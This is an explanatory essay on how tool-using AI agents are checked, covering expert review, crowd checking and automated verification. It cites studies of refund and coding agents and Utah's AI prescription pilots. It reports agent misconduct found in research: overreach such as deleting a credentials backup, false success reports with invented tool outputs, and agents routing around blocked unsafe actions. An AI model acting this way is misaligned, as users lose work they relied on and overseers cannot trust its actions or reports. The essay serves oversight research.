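# Expert review, crowd checking and automated verification of tool-using AI agents

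## Tool-using agents and the points at which their work can be checked

A tool-using agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling software tools and reading what they return. The tools let it search, run code, edit files, send messages or move money. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may have emptied a folder or charged a card before anyone reads its report. People who build, study and deploy agents disagree about what should make this work trustworthy: review by experts, checking by many non-experts, or automated verification by software.

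### The agent loop

Suppose an employee at a small online shop types this instruction to the shop's agent: "Refund order 1042 and let the customer know." The agent has three tools: lookup_order, issue_refund and send_email. A run without errors goes as follows.

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the employee's instruction, the shop's standing rules and a description of each tool.
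2. The model responds with a request to call lookup_order for order 1042. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt: one kettle, $40, the customer's address, and a note that card refunds take up to ten working days.
3. The model, run again on the longer prompt, requests issue_refund for order 1042 and $40. A confirmation comes back.
4. The model requests send_email, with the customer's address and a short text. Another confirmation comes back.
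5. The model produces a message that contains no tool call, telling the employee that the refund and the email have gone out. The loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents much the same cycle for its own software. A refund takes three calls, while a larger coding request can take dozens in sequence.

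The model requests tool calls, and ordinary software carries them out, so that software can also pause, refuse or record each call. The record of messages, calls and results is the agent's trace. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call, and nothing in the basic cycle tests whether the task, such as issuing a refund, succeeded. In long runs, when the prompt approaches the model's length limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

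A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool needs. Here the name is issue_refund and the arguments are an order number and an amount. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). The maintainers, writing as Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. (Automated installs inflate counts like this, but the standard is plainly common.)

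In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, every tool has a name and a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. A schema lets software reject a refund request that has no order number, but it does not help if the model has entered the wrong number, such as 1024 instead of 1042. Results carry an error flag, and the specification recommends passing tool errors back to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. This is usually done with a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny one action before it runs.

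### Four ways the refund can go wrong

The simplest failure is calling the wrong tool or giving it a wrong argument, as when the agent refunds the wrong amount or refunds somebody else's order. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test similar to the shop example, in which one model plays the customer and the agent works with 15 tools under a written store policy. They examined 36 failures by gpt-4o, then a leading model. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong argument or given the customer wrong information. In another 25%, it had made the wrong type of call, and in most of the rest it had left part of a request undone. Newer models break the rules less often. But when Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on airline tasks from the same benchmark, incorrect charges and refunds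 were still the most common violation.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. For example, the shop's agent might notice that the same customer bought a second kettle last month and refund that one too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as an unrequested phone call to an airport, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Both could be mistaken for helpfulness. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were trash. Three of them also destroyed a backup of login credentials.

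A false report is an agent's wrong account of what it did. For example, issue_refund might return an error and the agent might still tell the employee that the money is on its way. *HINTBench* (2026) defines the failure in almost the same way and gives the example of an agent that reports an email as sent when the email tool failed. *AgentDecept* (2026) records an online-return task in which the agent ran into login and software errors, invented tool outputs and return numbers, and claimed success.

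In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long but feasible file-review tasks and used the traces to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent read even one line. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unopened files. The researchers designed the tasks to strain thoroughness, so these rates should not be expected in short tasks such as a refund that takes three tool calls. False claims were also mostly overstatements in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), where 69.3% of them overstated what the work had achieved, some by treating a narrow test that passed as proof that the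 whole program would run.

The last kind is an answer that the agent's sources do not support. For example, the order record allows ten working days for a card refund, but the agent's email promises the money by Friday. Every call succeeded and the agent described them accurately, but it gave the customer an unsupported refund date. A checker can find a false report by comparing the agent's message with its trace, but has to open the source to find an unsupported answer.

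In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 failures that people had described on Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent reported an action it had never taken, and in only 0.8% it cited a source for something the source doesn't say. The researchers also showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users. A failure's rank on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had encountered it, and they rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. The low share of citation errors may therefore reflect how rarely users notice them more than how rarely agents make them.

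### Where a check can sit

A person or a program can check the agent's plan, a single tool call before it runs, the final output, or the whole run in a later audit.

| Point | Failures within reach | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A wrong approach; overreach that the plan spells out | Everything, since no action has run |
| A single call before it runs | A wrong tool or argument; overreach; an unsupported claim in an outgoing message | This call never happens, but earlier calls stand |
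| The final output | A false report; an unsupported answer | Drafts and unmerged code; not a refund or email already sent |
| A later audit | All four kinds, given the trace and the sources | Only what is reversible |

Earlier checks make mistakes easier to fix but give the checker less to examine. A plan for the refund, such as "look up the order, refund it, email the customer", doesn't show whether the agent will send $40 or $400. The agent can also depart from an approved plan. Departures from the expected course, such as a plan the user had accepted, made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected.

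The individual tool call is the natural place to stop a wrong refund, because the amount is visible and the money has not moved. The checker still needs something to compare the amount with, such as the order record. Rejecting the call does not end the run. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, discusses an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. That result comes from one study and needs replication, but the explanation is plausible, since checking calls one at a time may not reveal their combined effect.

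How much harm a check on the final output can prevent depends on what the agent produces. A reviewer can stop a harmful code change that is still waiting for approval, but can only correct the record once the agent has issued a refund. A check on the end state can also miss rules the agent broke along the way. Yao and colleagues grade an agent by comparing a shop's database with the correct final state, and note that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

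An audit can draw on the most evidence, including later evidence such as a complaint or a bank statement, but whether it can lead to a repair depends on the action. The shop may recover a mistaken refund, but nobody can unsend an email or take back private data that the agent has read. Under the grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the grader considers how reversible the actions were and whether the agent disclosed them, and gives credit for disclosure with a way to revert only where the action was reversible. The grader also treats an expansion of scope that the user explicitly approved mid-session as authorised, so whether a deletion counts as overreach can depend on that approval.

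### Why one success is not reliability

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners who deploy agents call reliability their top development challenge. Reliability here means doing the task correctly every time. A single successful demonstration is weak evidence of it, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

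Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k gives the chance that at least one does. If an agent completes a refund in 8 of 10 trial runs, the chance that two of those runs drawn at random both succeeded is (8 × 7) / (10 × 9), or 62%, while the chance that at least one did is 98%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can keep the best of several attempts, but a shop that refunds each customer once needs pass^k. On the retail tasks, gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row was under 25%.

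Agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their raw ability. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times per model and found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on open-ended web and file tasks. Part of their reliability score measures consistency, and an agent that fails every time is also consistent, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

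Length makes matters worse. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99 multiplied by itself once per step:

- 3 steps: 97%
- 20 steps: 82%
- 100 steps: 37%

To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, so the multiplication is best taken as a warning about long tasks. An agent that receives an error message can retry, so some errors do no harm. Errors also cluster. One wrong order number at the start makes every later call wrong, so many errors fall in the same run and more runs are error-free than the multiplication predicts. Failures cluster by task too. If all the retail tasks had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have produced eight straight successes only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was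 about 25%, so gpt-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. This helps a checker if someone can tell in advance which tasks are which.

### How to score a checker

Checkers make two kinds of error. A checker's miss rate is the share of bad actions or outputs it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good ones it blocks. Judging a checker requires both rates, since one that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

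Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds with 97% accuracy, so it gets 30 wrong. A checker with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate stops 27 of the 30 bad refunds and 97 of the 970 good ones. Nearly four in five of the 124 refunds on hold are fine, and whoever has to clear the queue will learn to expect that. As the agent improves, good refunds make up a larger share of the queue, even if the checker's error rates stay the same.

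Supporters of expert review hold that only someone with the skill to do the task, or to judge it professionally, can tell sound work from work that only looks sound. Supporters of crowd checking argue that the judgements of many non-experts, combined well, can come close to an expert's at a volume no group of experts could handle. Supporters of automated verification argue that only software can inspect every tool call before it runs, but they disagree about whether it should follow fixed rules or use a second model as the judge.

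## The case for expert human review

Supporters of expert review start from the fact that many tasks have no complete written standard. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up the online shop's slow product pages. The agent changes the site to save a copy of each page and show visitors that copy for the next hour. The pages now load quickly and every automated test passes. But the shop runs twenty-minute flash sales and honours whatever price the customer saw, so it could have to sell at the sale price after a sale has ended. Nobody wrote down how the sales work, because everyone at the shop knows. An engineer who has been through one flash sale would reject the change.

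The engineer might also notice that the agent solved the wrong problem. If the pages are slow because a colleague uploaded huge photographs, the shop needs smaller photographs rather than saved copies, though either fix would pass a speed test.

Doctors make the same argument about prescription renewals. One doctor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) objected to automating them, saying that patients who come back after six months have often changed and that an old prescription may no longer suit them. The American Medical Association has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Because a renewal repeats a doctor's earlier decision, a program could confirm the name, drug and dose and send the order to a pharmacy. But on this view, some of the facts that matter are missing from the record, and part of a doctor's skill is knowing what to ask the patient.

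When there is no written standard, expert judgement is the closest available substitute, and people who build other kinds of checker usually measure them against it. This argument does not require experts to be infallible.

### What teams with working agents do

Many teams that run agents seem to favor human review. In 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of those who answered the question on evaluation, 74% had people validate the agent's output, 52% used a model judge (a language model that grades the work) and 42% used rule-based checks. On a separate question, 68% said their agent runs at most about 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

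The interviews help explain these numbers. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and the team learns of a mistake only when money goes missing or a patient's approval is late. Coding agents were the exception, because a programmer can compile the code and run tests within minutes. Sixteen teams had also fixed the sequence of work in advance, so the agent could make choices only within each stage. They did this partly so an expert could follow what the agent was doing, though they also attributed the short step limits to unpredictable planning and slow responses.

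The 74% figure comes from only 31 people who answered an optional survey question, so sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Because respondents could tick several methods, their answers show only that 74% use human evaluation, although Pan and colleagues write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The interviews give the stronger wording some support, because every team with a model judge also had human reviewers. The human evaluators could be operators or end users as well as domain experts, so the share that relies on expert review must be lower, perhaps much lower.

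The sample is not representative either. The researchers recruited teams to interview from their own professional network, then expanded beyond it, and they advertised the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their interviewees were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed, so the step limits in particular may be out of date.

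There is good evidence that serious teams choose human review, and a believable explanation of why. But this evidence doesn't show that the review works, because the researchers asked teams how they check their agents and did not measure how many mistakes the checking caught.

### Reviewing a plan, a code change or a consultation

The quickest form of expert review is approving a plan. If the coding agent had first proposed "save a copy of each page for an hour", the engineer could have read and rejected that in seconds, before the agent wrote any code. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed go further and never let the agent act on its own proposal. On one team, the agent recommends a response to a failure in a live system and an engineer carries it out. On another, the agent can only read the live system and write bug reports for engineers.

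Reviewing finished work takes longer, because the expert has to reconstruct what the agent did and why. Software projects already had a procedure for this before agents were in use. A contributor submits a change, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and decides whether to accept it. Using an agent, a contributor can now produce in minutes a change that takes a maintainer an hour to read. The maintainer may still refuse the change even if it passes every test.

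LLVM, an open-source project whose software translates programs into machine code, responded by requiring contributors to read and review all AI-written code or text before they ask anyone else to. Its AI policy allows any tool, but the contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable for the change, and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy describes maintainers' time as scarce and advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand.

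According to It's FOSS, the stricter first draft borrowed heavily from the policy of Fedora, a Linux distribution, and would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. After months of discussion, its proposer dropped that approach in favour of more explicit duties to review the code and answer for it. A line limit is easy to enforce, but the length of a contribution is a poor measure of its quality. The duty to answer questions is harder to enforce, but a maintainer can test it with little effort, since someone who has never read the code will struggle with the first question about it. The contributor's own reading mostly spares experts from having to be the first to look at the code. It does not count as expert review, because a newcomer to LLVM may not know its unwritten requirements any better than the agent does.

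In a comparable arrangement in medicine, an expert authorises the result before it reaches the patient. AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text and works towards a diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version that could take a patient's history but had to leave all individual medical advice to an overseeing primary care doctor, who reviewed the case after the conversation. A randomised study of simulated consultations compared AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care doctors, all working under the same restriction.

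AMIE accurately followed the restriction on giving advice and outperformed both groups of clinicians, and the overseeing doctors strongly preferred its consultations. This is encouraging for expert review as a workflow, because one doctor could in principle authorise many consultations conducted by other people or AI systems. It is weaker evidence about safety. The patients were simulated, and the format may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they don't normally withhold advice during a consultation. The overseeing doctors' preference for well-prepared cases also doesn't show that they would notice a case that was wrong.

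### From full review to sampling in Utah

Having experts review every case indefinitely would use up most of the time an agent saves. A common compromise is to have them review every case at first and then, if the record is good, only a sample. Utah is trying this with real patients in a pilot that the company Doctronic has run since January 2026, in which an AI system handles prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of an existing prescription. The system looks up the patient's current prescriptions in an outside database, asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies and other drugs, and then either authorises the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

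The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the schedule for the doctors' review. In October 2026 the state added a pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels based on photographs of the face and a medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes that pilot's review schedule, which has the same structure.

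| Pilot | Doctors review before the prescription goes out | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors review a monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% |
| Nolla Health, acne | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% |

(Press accounts of the Doctronic pilot differ. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that the figure of 250 applied to each category of medication.)

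Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system escalated the other 28% of cases, and in 31% of clinical escalations the doctors thought it had been too cautious.

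The 97% approval rate is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first doctor questioned. The second review could raise the rate but not lower it. Nobody checked whether the first doctor had been too lenient in approving the other 91%.

Agreement rates also don't show what share of questionable requests the system would miss, which is the error that matters most here. Out of 100 requests, the system would escalate 28 and renew 72. If the doctors' verdicts on clinical escalations held for all 28, they would agree with about 19. Of the 72 renewals, the first doctor would question six or seven, and about two would satisfy neither doctor. The system would therefore let through about a quarter of the questionable requests by the first doctor's standard, or about a tenth if only renewals that satisfied neither doctor count as misses. These figures are rough because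 the sample was small, but they are more useful than "91% agreement" for deciding whether doctors can stop reviewing requests.

The pilot supports starting with full review. Before it began, Doctronic cited a study by its own scientists in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. In the pilot, the first doctor agreed with the AI on 91% of actual renewals. The two figures measure different tasks, so a system with a good record on one should still be reviewed on the other.

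About three months in, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. The company's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has since begun an independent review.

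In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the worry about the first phase, but much of the disagreement is about later phases. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state has kept it going but has removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

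### What a good record can justify

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two conditions for the acne pilot to move from one phase to the next. The AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physician's determination at least 95% of the time, and the system must not miss a single "hard stop", a case it should have sent straight to a doctor because the patient does not qualify for the drug. Having a separate condition for hard stops makes sense because a system can have an excellent average and still get the rare dangerous cases wrong. Whether a system reaches 95% also depends heavily on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's system would fail such a test if only the first doctor's verdict counted, but would pass if either doctor's approval were enough.

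Finding no dangerous prescriptions in a few hundred cases also doesn't show that they are very rare. If 1.2% of an AI's prescriptions were dangerous, doctors would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 250. So 250 clean cases rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1.2%, or 120 dangerous prescriptions in every 10,000. For 100 clean cases the limit is about 3%, and for 1,250 it is about 0.24%. Testing hard stops takes even more cases, since only some patients trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the system caught all ten, it could still miss a quarter of such patients in the long run.

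When doctors review only a sample of prescriptions, the review becomes more useful for finding repeated mistakes than for stopping individual ones. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular bad prescription, and the reviewer usually sees it after the patient has the drug. But if the system makes the same error with 22 patients, a 10% sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. With a 5% sample, it takes 45 patients to reach the same chance. Sampling therefore suits work where each mistake does little harm or can be corrected, which makes it more suitable for acne cream prescriptions than for prescriptions to treat an irregular heartbeat.

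The record also covers only one version of the system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found it too cautious. That may well be sensible, but the tuned system would be more permissive than the one the doctors reviewed. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with model upgrades, and kept old models running because newer ones broke workflows that had been reliable. If a developer changes the model or moves its threshold, the case for light sampling weakens, and at least a short return to full review seems warranted.

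### Choosing between research proposals

Nobody has a rule for deciding which research ideas are worth pursuing, so research is a good place to look for judgement that models lack. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared language models' choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

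On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 matches, compared with 46 expected by chance, so even the best model was hard to distinguish from one that was guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. General improvement in the models does not seem to have helped them detect whatever the experts were responding to.

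This is good evidence that expert judgement can contain something that current models do not reproduce, but weaker evidence that the experts are right. The labels record which proposal experts preferred, and nobody has carried out both proposals in each pair to see which produced more. If someone did, and the experts' choices produced more, the case for expert review would be considerably stronger. Choosing research is also an extreme case, because most of an agent's tasks in a shop or an office come closer to having a right answer.

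### Scarce experts who disagree

One objection to expert review is that a verdict depends to some extent on which expert gives it. Humans agreed with the expert labels on 77% of pairs, and in Utah the second doctor usually thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information.

Some disagreement comes from haste or missing information, and a second reader or a clearer form can reduce it. In the first phase of the acne pilot, two physicians review every prescription. Other disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and more careful reading will not remove it. Two doctors can agree on every fact about a patient and still differ on whether to insist on an appointment. Replacing them with software does not settle that question either, because somebody has to set the software's threshold, where the choice is harder to see.

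The shortage of doctors is the more serious difficulty. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, which is much of the reason for the pilot. At two minutes per renewal, a doctor would need 33 hours to review 1,000 renewals, or a little over three hours to review a 10% sample.

Supporters of expert review reply that experts can write criteria once and leave others to apply them. For Utah's second renewal pilot, which covers psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce lists conditions under which the AI must immediately hand the patient to a clinician, including suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects. Several of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* use expert judgments in a similar way for testing. They start with a set of questions and approved answers, collect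 real interactions, and have experts extend the set as new kinds of case appear. Two teams spent months gathering and labelling data, but the result can be reused on later cases.

Experts can also concentrate on the cases that need them. In the teams that Pan and colleagues describe, a model judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts receive the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, experts would never see the mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

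These replies are convincing, but they justify a smaller role for experts. Once an expert has written a criterion down, software or a less skilled person can often apply it. The engineer at the shop could add a rule against saving any page that shows a price, and no engineer would need to look for that mistake again. Experts are still needed to spot requirements that nobody has thought to write down, which people often discover only when they see one broken. That is a reason to keep experts reading a sample of finished work even after the criteria look complete.

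## The case for checking by crowds

Anyone who can read can compare a shop's return policy with what its AI agent told a customer. Supporters of crowd checking think much of an agent's work can be checked this way, and that it makes little sense to have it wait for scarce experts. They argue that many independent judgements, well combined, can match those of a few experts at lower cost, and that a large public notices problems a small team would miss.

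A crowd is more likely than a small team to catch a mistake because only one reader has to spot it. Suppose the shop's agent writes a public help page with the wrong deadline for returns, and each reader has a 1% chance of noticing the error. A team of five would catch it about 5% of the time, and 300 readers would catch it about 95% of the time. But if each reader also has a 1% chance of wrongly complaining about a correct page, roughly 95% of correct pages will draw at least one false complaint from 300 readers. So a crowd can be very good at finding possible mistakes, but someone still has to decide which ones are real.

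Crowds check AI systems in three main ways. Paid workers check answers against sources, users compare or rate different agents' outputs, and communities annotate public claims or report faulty tools. Each method needs a way to combine many judgements into one.

### Combining the judgements

The simplest way is a majority vote. If an odd number n of checkers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

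P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checkers out of n. With five checkers who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five, which adds up to 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 32%.

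| Each checker is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 95% |
| 60% of the time | 68% | 79% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 21% |

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. People can easily fall below half on a question with a tempting wrong answer. The result also assumes that the checkers' errors are independent, which isn't true if they copy one another or all ask the same chatbot.

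A plain vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, gives them different weights. As *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains, it describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer when a given answer is true. If the question is whether a source supports a claim, the table amounts to the worker's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Nobody knows the true answers in advance, so the method estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together:

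1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these guesses and fill in the worker's table.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to workers who look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one worker who is right 90% of the time marks a claim as supported, and five workers who are each right 60% of the time mark it as unsupported. The first worker's answer multiplies the odds that the claim is supported by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other five answers together divide those odds by (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6. If the odds started even, the method narrowly favors the first worker's answer. A worker who ticks "supported" every time has no influence, because that answer is equally likely whether or not the claim is supported.

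*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions behind weighting workers by their estimated reliability. Workers' errors must be independent once the true answer is fixed, and a worker must be equally reliable on every question with the same true answer. Someone who is good at checking delivery dates would therefore get the same weight on drug interactions. And if most workers share a misconception, the first guesses at the true answers will be wrong, and the few workers who know better will look unreliable.

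Political claims break the independence assumption badly, since people on the same side tend to make the same mistakes. Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), deals with this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, give the formula that its software fits to the ratings:

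predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the software learns the viewpoints that best account for differences in how people vote. It does this without labels for who is on the left or the right. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, X shows a note to everyone only if the note's helpfulness term reaches 0.40.

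In a simplified case, half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1, and the average and leniency terms add up to 0.4 for everyone. A note gets 90 ratings of 1 ("helpful") from the +1 camp and ten ratings of 0 ("not helpful") from the −1 camp. It has 90% approval, but a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5 explain the votes exactly, because the prediction is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the −1 camp. The note stays hidden because its helpfulness is low. If 90% of both camps had approved, only a helpfulness of 0.5 would explain the votes, and X would show the note. The real software also penalises large helpfulness terms more heavily than large viewpoint terms, so it credits a note with broad appeal only when viewpoints can't explain its ratings.

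This seems to work better than a plain vote. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an 84% supermajority, the reduction was 22%. The new method's reduction fell to 26% in a second survey in April 2022. Some drop was to be expected, because the team had picked the algorithm for doing well in the first survey, and the second survey also included notes that scored too low for public display.

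According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's software still places everyone on a single line of viewpoints, so it can miss a split along another line. It also measures broad approval rather than truth.

### Paid workers who check sources: a short history

Some of the first language models that searched the web depended on paid checkers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search, collect quotations and answer questions with references. They hired 56 contractors, who wrote example answers and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. At about ten minutes each, the comparisons alone took roughly 3,600 hours.

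The contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did not have to establish whether an answer was true, which would have taken difficult and subjective research. Contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Most had a degree, all had passed a paid trial, and the five most active provided about half the data, so they were not a random sample of the public.

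Nakano and colleagues also acknowledged that training a model on these judgements gives it an incentive to pick references that checkers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

Two years later, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used 34 trained workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to audit four commercial products that answered questions with citations. The workers opened the cited pages and judged whether they supported each sentence. Only 51.5% of sentences had full support, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. (These products have since changed or closed, so the rates are of historical interest.)

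The audit is still a good model of how to use a crowd. Each answer with citations took about four minutes to check and cost $1. When three workers checked the same answers, pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement. On a yes-or-no question, two independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time. If these workers were about that accurate, a majority of three would be right about 97% of the time, for $3 an answer. But workers also agree when they make the same mistake, so the true figure could be lower.

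The same workers also rated how useful the answers seemed, and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5. YouChat was rated the most useful and had the least accurate citations, while Bing Chat was rated the least useful and had the most accurate citations. With only four products, this pattern could be partly luck. Still, the gap between the high ratings and the poor citations suggests that the question put to a crowd matters a great deal, since people who were impressed by an answer could find its faults once they had to open the source.

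In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses a language model to fact-check long answers. It splits an answer into single facts, runs Google searches on each and checks whether the results support it. They compared its verdicts with those of crowd annotators and reported that SAFE was usually right in a sample of cases where the two disagreed, and that it cost far less.

Other researchers soon used SAFE to measure factuality. *FactAlign* (2024) adapted SAFE's procedure to score new models, replacing Google searches with Wikipedia searches, and checked the adapted version against the original. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) then found that a simpler checker agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did. In one case, repetitive search snippets had led SAFE to mark as true the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.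 The simpler checker judged the claim correctly after one search, while SAFE had run five.

Software now does some of the routine checking that paid workers used to do, but researchers still need the workers' judgements to find out which software to trust. This takes much less work, because a few hundred careful human judgements can test a program that then makes millions of judgements itself.

### Users who vote on the results

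Users are cheaper than paid workers, and they know what they wanted from the agent. In an arena, a website for comparing models, a user enters a request, sees two anonymous responses and votes for the better one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) is the largest published study of this kind on models that search the web. It includes 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, collected in seven weeks from users in 136 countries.

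They then tested whether users prefer answers with good citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page it cited. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in the statistical model. An answer with one more unit of either kind, on the study's common scale, has about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

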